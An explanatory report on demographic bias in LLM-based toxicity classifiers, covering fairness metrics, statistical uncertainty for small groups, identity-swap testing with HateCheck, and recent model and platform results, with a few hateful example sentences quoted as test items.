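# Demographic bias in LLM toxicity classifiers and the effect of prompting on it

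## Toxicity classifiers built on language models and the groups they affect

A toxicity classifier labels text as toxic, hateful or offensive. Social media companies use these classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse circulates online and whom it targets. For years most were small models trained only for this task. Many are now large language models (LLMs), general systems that predict text and can therefore answer questions such as whether a comment is hateful. Classifiers' error rates differ between demographic groups. A classifier may miss insults against women more often than the same insults against Muslims, or flag harmless posts more often when the writer uses a particular dialect. A disparity is a difference between groups in an error rate or another stated measure.

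An LLM takes its instructions in ordinary language, so they are easy to change. An operator can tell the model to judge as a person of a certain background would, give it a definition of hate speech, or ask it to treat all groups equally. It is much less clear whether these additions reduce disparities between groups or only move the errors elsewhere.

### From comment to decision

Suppose someone posts the comment "Honestly, old people should stay off the roads." The classifier's operator puts it in a prompt, which might ask whether the comment is toxic and allow the answers "toxic" and "not toxic". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If "toxic" gets 0.56, "not" gets 0.24, and other tokens share the rest, the score for "toxic" is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70.

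The operator can take the likelier label, which here is toxic, or set a cut-off. The system flags the comment at a cut-off of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Raising the cut-off raises the flagging threshold, which is how hateful a text must be before the classifier flags it, so the classifier flags fewer texts.

Operators who cannot see these probabilities, or do not want to work with them, ask the model for a written verdict instead. Wang and Song (2026) did this with four commercial models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. Their prompt specified what to look for and which labels were allowed, and asked for a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a rationale (the words or reasons a model gives for its label). They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. The model generates the confidence score and rationale as text, so a written "0.9"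 may not match the probability it computed for the label, and the rationale may not describe what caused the label.

The platform then acts on the label. ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study of LLM moderation and human rights, lists automated removal, flagging, behaviour detection and user notification among the current uses. The harm from a mistake also depends on the action taken. A post flagged for human review gets a second reading, but if a post is removed, the user has to appeal.

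Wang and Song study general-purpose instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow many kinds of instructions. Only the prompt makes them toxicity classifiers. Other models receive further training for moderation. Meta's Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, is one such model. It returns a short verdict of safe or unsafe, and much of its standard for judging text is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

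Specialised training does not remove disparities. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score (which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hateful texts that the model finds) of 85.5% on 7,838 labelled texts. The score was 89.6% for texts about religion but 78.3% for texts about sexuality, where the model missed 27% of the hateful texts, against 15% for religion. Among narrower groups, the score was highest for Christians, at 92.8%, and lowest for straight people, at 63.5%, so the model does not simply perform worse on texts about minorities. The texts differ from group to group, however, so some of the gap may reflect harder examples or a different mix of hateful and harmless ones.

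### Target, author and annotator

A demographic group can enter this process in more than one way, and discussions of "bias" often run the possibilities together.

The target group is the group a text is about or attacks. In "My gay neighbours make the best jam on the street", the target group is gay people and the comment is friendly. If a classifier flags this comment as toxic but passes the same sentence about Catholic neighbours, the error depends on the target group.

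The author group is the demographic group of the person who wrote the text. A classifier is seldom told this group, but dialect can reveal it. For example, "I been told y'all that man can't cook" uses "been" as many speakers of African American English do, to place an event well in the past. The sentence doesn't target a demographic group, so if a classifier scores it as more hostile than its standard English equivalent, the difference comes from how the author writes.

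The annotator group is the group of the people whose ratings serve as the reference. Some raters will take "Your English is so good! Where are you really from?" as a compliment. Others, who have heard it since childhood, may mark it as offensive. A classifier whose labels match either set of raters reproduces that set's judgment, whatever the comment's author intended.

A single comment can involve all these roles, as when an older woman jokes about older women and young men rate the joke. We can learn little about one role from evidence about another. For example, a classifier could catch insults against Black and white people equally well and still flag harmless posts by Black authors more often than harmless posts by white authors.

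The two basic kinds of error also harm different people. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags. A false positive first harms the author, who may lose a post or an account. It also harms readers, particularly when the post was part of a group's own conversation about itself. According to a leaked Meta document cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time. That figure concerns an older system with a different task, but it gives a sense of how much false positives can harm one community.

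The false-negative rate is the share of toxic texts that the classifier misses. These misses mainly harm the target group, whose members keep seeing the abuse. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust with the words "6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A classifier that received only the overlaid text would have little evidence that the video is toxic.

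Missed harassment and wrongly flagged content can both harm the same group. EFF quotes the LGBTQ advocacy organisation GLAAD as saying that poorly supervised moderation systems can fail to curb harassment and also suppress legitimate LGBTQ content. Lowering the flagging threshold for every text would catch more harassment but also suppress more legitimate content.

### Why "toxic" has no single correct answer

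Measuring a toxicity classifier's error rate requires a correct label for each comment, and that label depends partly on how toxicity is defined. Some definitions cover any remark rude enough to drive people out of a conversation, while others cover only hate speech, meaning attacks on people because of a protected characteristic such as religion or sex. "You are an idiot" is toxic only under the broader definition.

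A test's definition of hate affects measured accuracy. Wang and Song found 9.5 times as many texts misclassified by all four of their models as they would have expected if the models had erred independently. These shared errors clustered in abuse of individuals, which the models classified as hateful but the test's narrower definition excluded. The errors were largely due to this difference in definition, so not all of them should be considered malfunctions.

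People who share a definition still disagree about cases. Datasets usually resolve these disagreements with a gold label, which is treated as correct and is often the annotators' majority vote. For example, suppose ten people rate the remark about good English. The eight who grew up in the country find it harmless, and the two immigrants find it offensive. The gold label is "harmless", so a classifier that returns "harmless" is scored as correct even though every immigrant on the panel disagrees. If the panel had eight immigrants and two locals, and each group voted the same way as before, the same output would count as a false negative. A dataset that stores only the gold label doesn't record this disagreement.

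Companies face the same difficulty. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) shows a rise in the measured prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook, which the company attributes largely to changes in reviewer training and review procedures. These changes affect how reviewers label the samples, so the actual amount of bullying may hardly have changed.

Reviewers' judgments also influence the models. Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. Meta writes in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a model's output with that of its most experienced reviewers before letting the model make real decisions. Accuracy here means agreement with those reviewers, so it matters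 who they are and which languages they speak. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistencies and inaccuracies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few annotators who speak these languages.

### Changing the judgment through the prompt

Prompt conditioning means adding text to the prompt to change a classifier's judgments without changing its weights. It works because the model computes the probability of each label from everything in the prompt. An extra sentence can move the score for a comment from 0.45 to 0.55, which reverses the decision if the cut-off is 0.5.

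A persona prompt instructs the model to judge as a person with stated demographic traits, for instance "You are a 60-year-old Muslim woman. Would you find this comment offensive?" It is meant to change whose judgment the classifier reproduces, so it bears most directly on the annotator group. Operators may also hope that it will correct a disparity between target groups, because they expect a simulated member of a group to notice insults against that group, but this claim needs separate evidence.

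A definition or policy sets out what counts as toxic. It may be one sentence or several pages of platform rules, and it may list the groups it protects. If a model's labels differ from its operator's judgments only because they are based on different concepts of toxicity, a definition ought to help.

A fairness instruction is a direct request for even treatment, such as "Apply the same standard whichever group the comment mentions." It adds no information about the comment or the rules. For it to work, the model must detect its own uneven treatment of groups and correct for it, and a one-sentence instruction may not be enough to make that happen.

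Operators normally add the prompt text to every comment, including those the classifier already judged correctly. An instruction that makes a model generally more suspicious will catch more insults against women, but it will probably also flag more jokes among women. Models also do not always follow the wording they receive. When Wang and Song added a definition that names sex as a protected characteristic, their models still missed a disproportionate number of hateful statements about women, and one model began to overlook hostility towards immigrants, whom the definition does not mention.

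### Earlier findings

Researchers described the main disparities before LLMs were used to classify toxicity. In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences containing identity words such as "gay", because those words had appeared disproportionately often in the toxic comments in its training data. In 2019 Sap and colleagues and, separately, Davidson and colleagues reported that classifiers flagged tweets in African American English more readily than other tweets. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, uses short constructed cases that each test one specific ability, instead of collections of real posts. Classifiers based on BERT, an earlier language model, misjudged HateCheck's abusive cases about women roughly twice as often as those about other groups. In September 2026 Wang and Song ran HateCheck on four models.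 All four exceeded 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and the accuracy on harmless ones, but two missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups.

### Use by platforms

Automated moderation is much older than LLMs. EFF traces it from spam filters and keyword lists, through Facebook's use of AI against extremist content in 2017, to the 2020 pandemic, when platforms lost much of their human workforce and replaced it with automation. Platforms are now changing how much of the remaining human judgment they hand over to language models.

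In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for content enforcement across its apps, once they consistently outperform its current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that these systems build on LLMs. Meta said that they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. It also said that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also promised to guard against bias, but the results it published with the announcement cover scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate speech, and do not compare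 demographic groups.

The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a June 2026 Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for some content formats by the end of the year. LLMs had already replaced about half of all human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the same report. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta answered that in tests since March its models had made 13% fewer errors than humans and found 10% more actual violations. Both statements could be true, because models that make 13% fewer errors on average can still make more errors for a small group.

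Meta's public statistics cannot settle the point, because the headline figures pool all policy areas and all users and so cannot show whose harmless posts were removed. For the third quarter of 2025, the company estimated that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of items there in a quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million. The error rate stayed about the same in the following quarter, apart from a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The headline figures also leave out abuse that stayed up.

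The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has pressed for more detail. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but warned of inherent biases and of trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They also urged Meta to publish its test results. On 1 October 2026 the Board opened a study meant to guide the whole industry, for which it has had early, confidential access to Meta's system. In its call for comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks how companies can let models consider context while preventing bias, and how to test and audit the results.

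## Measuring error gaps between groups

To look for disparities, researchers sort texts with gold labels by group, usually the target group, though the same calculations work for author groups when the authors are known. For each group, they count the toxic texts that the classifier flags (true positives, TP) and misses (false negatives, FN), and the harmless texts that it flags (false positives, FP) and does not flag (true negatives, TN). The common measures combine these counts in different ways, so a classifier can appear to treat two groups alike on one measure but not on another.

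### Error rates and equalized odds

A group's false-positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), and its false-negative rate is FN / (FN + TP). An error-rate gap is the difference in either rate between two groups, or between one group and all other texts. If a classifier flags 6% of harmless texts about immigrants and 2% of harmless texts about older people, the false-positive gap is four percentage points.

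Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, which equals one minus the false-negative rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines two fairness standards based on error rates. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its decision is independent of group given the correct label. With two labels, this means that false-positive rates and false-negative rates are each equal across groups. Equal opportunity is a weaker standard that covers only people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, the favourable outcome for someone who writes a harmless post is that it stays up, so equal opportunity for writers means equal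 false-positive rates. The targets of toxic posts have more reason to care about equal false-negative rates.

Equalized odds, unlike demographic parity, allows a classifier to flag different shares of the texts about different groups. Hardt and colleagues reject demographic parity because it can rule out a perfect classifier. If one group attracts more abuse than another, a classifier that makes no mistakes will flag more of the texts about it.

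### When one group attracts more abuse

The share of comments judged toxic differs by the group they mention. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) collected 1.8 million comments from online forums for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Human raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 14% of those that mentioned women and 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

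Suppose that a classifier flags 10% of harmless texts and misses 20% of toxic ones, both for texts about older people and for texts about immigrants. It satisfies equalized odds. But 10% of the texts about older people are toxic, against 30% of the texts about immigrants. With 1,000 texts about each group, the counts are:

| | Older people | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 700 |
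| Toxic texts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 90 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 47% | 77% |
| F1 | 59% | 79% |

More than half of the flags on texts about older people are wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter of the flags on texts about immigrants. This gap arises because a smaller share of the texts about older people are toxic, so false flags make up more of the total even though the classifier's error rates are no higher for that group.

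Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relation between these quantities in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate (the share of texts that are toxic), FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision. The equation follows from counting flags. Out of every 1,000 texts, the classifier correctly flags 1,000 × p × (1 − FNR) toxic ones. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the number of harmless texts, 1,000 × (1 − p), gives the false-positive rate.

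Suppose the operator wants a flag to be equally reliable for both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. To raise precision for older people to 77% while still missing 20% of the toxic texts, the classifier would have to flag only 2.6% of the harmless texts about them. The rate for immigrants would still be 10%, almost four times as high. Better detection alone could not raise precision to 77%, because 90 false flags would require about 309 correct ones, and there are only 100 toxic texts about older people. When base rates differ, a classifier cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups unless it never flags a harmless text.

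Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The score's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data had reoffended, against 39% of the white defendants.

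*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cut-off. Applied to toxicity, its first condition is that scores should be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the texts about a group that score 0.7 are toxic. The second is that harmless texts should have the same average score in every group, and the third is the same requirement for toxic texts. A scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly.

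A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of toxic texts and y the average score of harmless ones, both the same across the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, and therefore y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x). This makes y one ninth of (1 − x) for older people, with a base rate of 10%, and three sevenths of (1 − x) for immigrants, with a base rate of 30%. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method that nearly meets all three conditions must be close to one of the two exceptions.

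They don't recommend which condition to give up. For toxicity classifiers, error rates are usually the better starting point, because they describe what happens to people who write harmless posts and to targets of toxic ones. Precision matters more to a reviewer working through a queue of flags, but it depends heavily on the share of toxic texts in the test. If half the texts were toxic, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 89% with the same error rates. F1 also depends on this share, so gaps in F1 like those in *PersonaHate* can't be read directly as differences in how a model treats groups.

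### Measures that do not need a cut-off

Error rates depend on the cut-off score above which the operator flags a text. Suppose two harmless texts about a group score 0.40 and 0.65, and two toxic ones score 0.80 and 0.90. Among all other texts, which Borkan and colleagues call the background, the harmless ones score 0.10 and 0.20 and the toxic ones 0.60 and 0.70. A cut-off of 0.5 flags one of the group's two harmless texts and none of the background's. At 0.75 this false-positive gap disappears, but the classifier misses both toxic texts in the background.

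The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means some cut-off separates the two kinds perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5. Borkan and colleagues compute the AUC on three selections of texts.

Subgroup AUC uses only texts about the group. A low value means the classifier has trouble telling the toxic ones from the harmless ones. In the example it is 1, because both toxic texts score higher than both harmless ones.

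BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative, where "positive" means toxic) compares harmless texts about the group with toxic texts from the background. A low value means that harmless texts about the group often score higher than toxic texts about other subjects, which leads to false positives at many cut-offs. In the example, the BPSN AUC is 0.75 because three of the four pairs are in the right order. In the fourth, the harmless text scores 0.65 and the toxic text 0.60.

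BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic texts about the group with harmless texts about other subjects (the background). A low value means that the toxic texts often score lower than the harmless ones, which leads to false negatives. In the example, BNSP AUC is 1.

Borkan and colleagues simulated classifiers with different faults to see how the measures respond:

| Simulated fault | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
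|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the group are much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Scores for the group are much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Toxic and harmless texts about the group overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Scores for the group are slightly too high | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The last fault barely registers, because a single cut-off can still separate toxic from harmless texts in both the group and the background. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares pairs of texts with the same label, one about the group and one from the background. If harmless texts from both sets have similar scores, the group's text has the higher score in about half of the pairs, and the gap is close to 0. The gap is 0.5 if the group's texts always have the higher score and −0.5 if they never do. It is 0.42 for the slight shift in the table. Whether such a shift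 does harm depends on where the operator puts the cut-off.

They then tested two versions of the classifier behind Perspective, a public service that scores comments for toxicity, on 77,000 sentences built from templates. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, so it was good at telling toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means that more often than not it scored a harmless sentence with the word higher than a toxic sentence without it. After the developers added harmless training examples with such words, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. The average equality gap for harmless sentences with the word fell only from 0.50 to 0.45, so their scores were still unusually high.

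*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an older measure, pinned AUC, to audit commercial moderation services, and describes it as the most reliable measure of its kind for comparing groups. It is a single AUC calculated on a sample in which half the texts concern the group and the other half come at random from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues had abandoned it because it changes with the share of toxic texts in each group, and because a single number can hide different kinds of fault. Those shares differ so much in real comments that the three separate AUCs are safer. An audit of a working system also needs the error rates that users experience at the platform's chosen cut-off, which none of these AUCs gives.

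### The mix of sentences in a test

Even a correctly calculated error rate can mislead if the test contains different kinds of sentences for different groups. One example is reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs and 2% of harmless sentences that only mention a group, and these rates are the same for every group. In the test, 10% of the harmless sentences about gay people contain reclaimed slurs, and none of those about Buddhists do. The false-positive rate is then 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.8% for gay people and 2% for Buddhists. The rate for gay people is almost three times as high, although the classifier treats each kind of sentence the same way regardless of the group.

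In Wang and Song's test, for example, one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives for Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that were identical except for the group, the model flagged those about Black people 3.6 percentage points more often. The confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 7.8 points, so the remaining difference may be very small.

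The mix can also hide unequal treatment. If the classifier flagged 5.8% of plain mentions of Muslims, its false-positive rate for Muslims would match the rate for gay people, and an auditor might conclude that it treats both groups equally. More generally, Hardt and colleagues point out that measures using only the correct label, the decision and the group cannot distinguish between different causes of the same pattern.

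The 5.8% is still real. If gay users' posts contain reclaimed slurs as often as the test does, their harmless posts will be removed more often. The overall rate is the right one for estimating that burden, if the test resembles what people actually post. To find out whether the name of the group causes the errors, researchers have to hold the rest of the sentence constant, as in Wang and Song's within-template excess error, or use a statistical tool such as a Rasch model to separate the severity of each text from the classifier's threshold.

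Tests built from templates also have a weakness, because people seldom write like templates. The second version of Perspective's classifier did much better than the first on template sentences and short real comments, but the improvement was much smaller when Borkan and colleagues included longer comments.

### Small groups and combinations of groups

Test sets are samples, and the samples for some groups are very small. Each error rate is estimated from only part of a group's sample, which makes it even less certain. Suppose a test set has 200 texts about a group, and 10% of them are toxic. The false-negative rate is then based on only the 20 toxic texts. If the classifier misses four of them, the rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%.

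The textbook formula for a 95% interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), where r is the measured rate and n is the number of texts. If the classifier misses none of the 20 toxic texts, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows in simulations that such intervals are too narrow for small test sets. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which gave the 8% to 42% above, or a simple Bayesian interval. With no misses in 20 texts, both give an upper limit of about 16%.

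The gap between two groups' error rates is less certain than either rate. If a classifier flags 2 of 50 harmless texts about one group and 6 of 50 about another, the gap is 8 points. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 19 points, so the data are compatible with no gap or a very large one. With 1,000 harmless texts about each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 6 to 10 points.

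These calculations assume that the texts are independent, which they often aren't. Seven versions of the same template, each with a different group, share most of their wording. Wang and Song therefore calculated their intervals by drawing whole templates at random, 2,000 times over, and measuring how much the result varied. Results from two prompts on the same texts aren't independent either, and Bowyer and colleagues describe how to analyse such paired results using the difference on each item.

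Intersectional groups, such as Muslim women or older Black men, combine several characteristics. A classifier can treat Muslims and women acceptably on average and still do badly on texts about Muslim women, so combinations are worth testing. But each added characteristic divides the texts into smaller groups. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how small a group can be before a test can no longer detect a disparity. They compared the share of unfavourable decisions in a group with the share in the whole population, at the usual 5% significance level. If a classifier flags 30% of all texts, at least six texts in a group of ten must be flagged for the difference to be statistically significant. If it flags half of all texts, the group needs nine flags. If it flags 90%, even flagging every text in a group of fewer than 35 would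 not be significant.

Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real disparities, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. Auditors can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test, but the correction makes real disparities in small groups even harder to detect.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't easily explain. It defines this "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 8 points with an interval from 6 to 10 counts as 6, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as 0. This keeps noise out of the total, but a 0 can mean either that the groups fare equally or that the test had too few texts to tell. A company could therefore lower its score by testing fewer texts. *The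 Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) addresses that incentive with measures based on hypothesis tests that encourage collecting more data. Until there is enough data, calling the result for a small group unknown is more accurate than calling it fair.

### What averages hide

Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, according to a summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026). Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

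Researchers who calculate a result for each group often then combine the results into one number. A plain average can hide one group with very poor results. If nine groups have an AUC of 0.95 and a tenth has 0.60, the average is still 0.915. For the hate speech detection dataset *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) instead combined the results for ten communities with a power mean, which raises each value to a power p, averages the powers and takes the p-th root. A negative p gives low values more weight. With p = −5, the power mean in the example is 0.84.

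Such averages are especially risky in studies of prompts. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave language models political personas in *Navigating the digital spectrum* and found that the effects on hate speech detection were modest compared with those of model size and target group. Larger differences between groups can therefore hide the effect of a prompt, and changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that a model misses 20% of toxic texts about women and 10% of those about immigrants, and that a new prompt reverses the two figures. The average stays at 15% and the gap at 10 points, even though the prompt has moved errors from one group to the other.

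The definition that Wang and Song added to their prompt had a milder effect of this kind on one model, Hy4 Preview. The model's excess false-negative rate fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for women, which could be due to chance, and rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points for immigrants, a statistically significant increase.

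## Identical sentences about different groups

Wang and Song could detect shifts of a few percentage points because every sentence in their main comparison has six counterparts that differ from it only in the group they name. In this kind of test, called an identity-swap test, a researcher changes only the group in a sentence and checks whether the classifier's verdict changes. If it does, the reason cannot be that the groups appeared in different kinds of sentences.

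Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed measuring the average change in a text's score when the group it names is replaced with other groups. One classifier they examined gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability.

This measure and equalized odds can give different results. Suppose all texts about Christians in a dataset discuss church services and all texts about Muslims discuss food. A classifier could have the same error rates on both sets and still change its prediction whenever one group's name replaces the other. Conversely, a classifier that ignores the group will have unequal error rates if it classifies texts about church services more accurately than texts about food.

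### How HateCheck works

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) looked for what classifiers get wrong by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. They then wrote 29 small tests, 18 of which cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberately misspelled insults. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

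Most of the sentences in HateCheck come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]", where [IDENTITY] is women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template, so that no group lost more sentences than another. This left 3,728 sentences.

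Wang and Song's main comparison uses the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups with the same gold label, for a total of 2,947 sentences. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Another 132 templates exist only for some groups, and most of them contain reclaimed slurs or harmless words that look like slurs.

### Within-template excess error

For each template, Wang and Song compare the error on one group's sentence with the average error on the other groups' versions of it. They then average the difference over all templates:

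excess error of group g = (1/T) × Σ [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over all other groups h ]

T is the number of templates, and the sum runs over every template t. e(t, g) is 1 if the classifier misjudges the template's sentence about group g and 0 otherwise. The formula gives an excess false-negative rate for hateful templates and an excess false-positive rate for harmless ones.

Here is an invented example with four hateful templates and three groups, where 1 marks a miss:

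| Template | Women | Muslims | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For women, template A contributes 1 − 0 = 1, and template B contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Template C contributes 0, and so does D, because the classifier misses that sentence whichever group it names. The excess for women is 1.5 / 4, or 37.5 percentage points. The excess is 0 for Muslims and −37.5 points for immigrants.

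The three values always add up to zero with this formula, so a negative value may only reflect another group's excess. The result for women equals their miss rate (75%) minus the average miss rate of the other two groups (37.5%), so the formula is an ordinary comparison of error rates. The control comes from restricting the test to templates that every group shares.

### Results for four current models

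On 24 and 25 September 2026, Wang and Song ran the test on four commercial models. They gave each model the same short prompt to look for hate speech, without defining the term. The balanced accuracy in the table covers all of HateCheck, and the other columns cover the 325 shared hateful templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women, in points (95% interval) | Templates where the verdict depends on the group |
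|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 0.9% |

Hy4 missed 32 of the hateful sentences about women, or about a tenth, but on average only one or two per cent of the same sentences about other groups. It also had an excess of misses for immigrants, of 2.9 percentage points (1.0 to 5.1). No other group had a clear excess of misses in any model.

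Many of the sentences that Hy4 missed are openly hateful. Eight express strong dislike, as in "I really can't stand women like you." Three describe women in very negative terms, such as "Women are just so sickening." Nine are misspelled versions of hateful sentences. Hy4 often missed both a sentence and its misspelled version, and the statistical analysis treats the two as separate templates. The 32 misses are therefore not independent, and the interval for Hy4 is probably somewhat too narrow, but its lower end is far enough from zero that this hardly affects the finding.

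Overall accuracy did not predict the size of the gap. MiniMax had the lowest balanced accuracy but also the smallest excess for women. It missed only two hateful sentences about them, so the gap could only be small. However, it also flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, with no marked difference between groups. Its small gap on hateful sentences may be due as much to a general tendency to flag as to equal treatment.

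Sending verdicts with low written confidence scores to a human reviewer would do little to narrow the gap in missed sentences, because the models' average confidence when wrong did not differ systematically between groups. For MiniMax, 84% of all errors had a confidence score of at least 0.9.

### Comparison with earlier classifiers

Röttger and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of labelled tweets. They reported accuracy across the 421 templates used for every group, counting hateful and harmless sentences together. The first version classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The second did worst on sentences about disabled people, at 37.1%, followed by women at 52.3%. Since the two versions had the same architecture, the difference probably comes from their training data.

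Applying the excess error formula to these figures, with hateful and harmless templates pooled, gives an excess of about 36 points for women in the first BERT model. Hy4, the worst of the 2026 models, has an excess of about 6 points, also for women.

Two commercial services in the original study had almost the same accuracy for every group. Perspective classified about 80% of the sentences correctly whichever group they named. SiftNinja, a moderation service from Two Hat, classified about 25% correctly for each group, because it flagged only 9% of hateful sentences.

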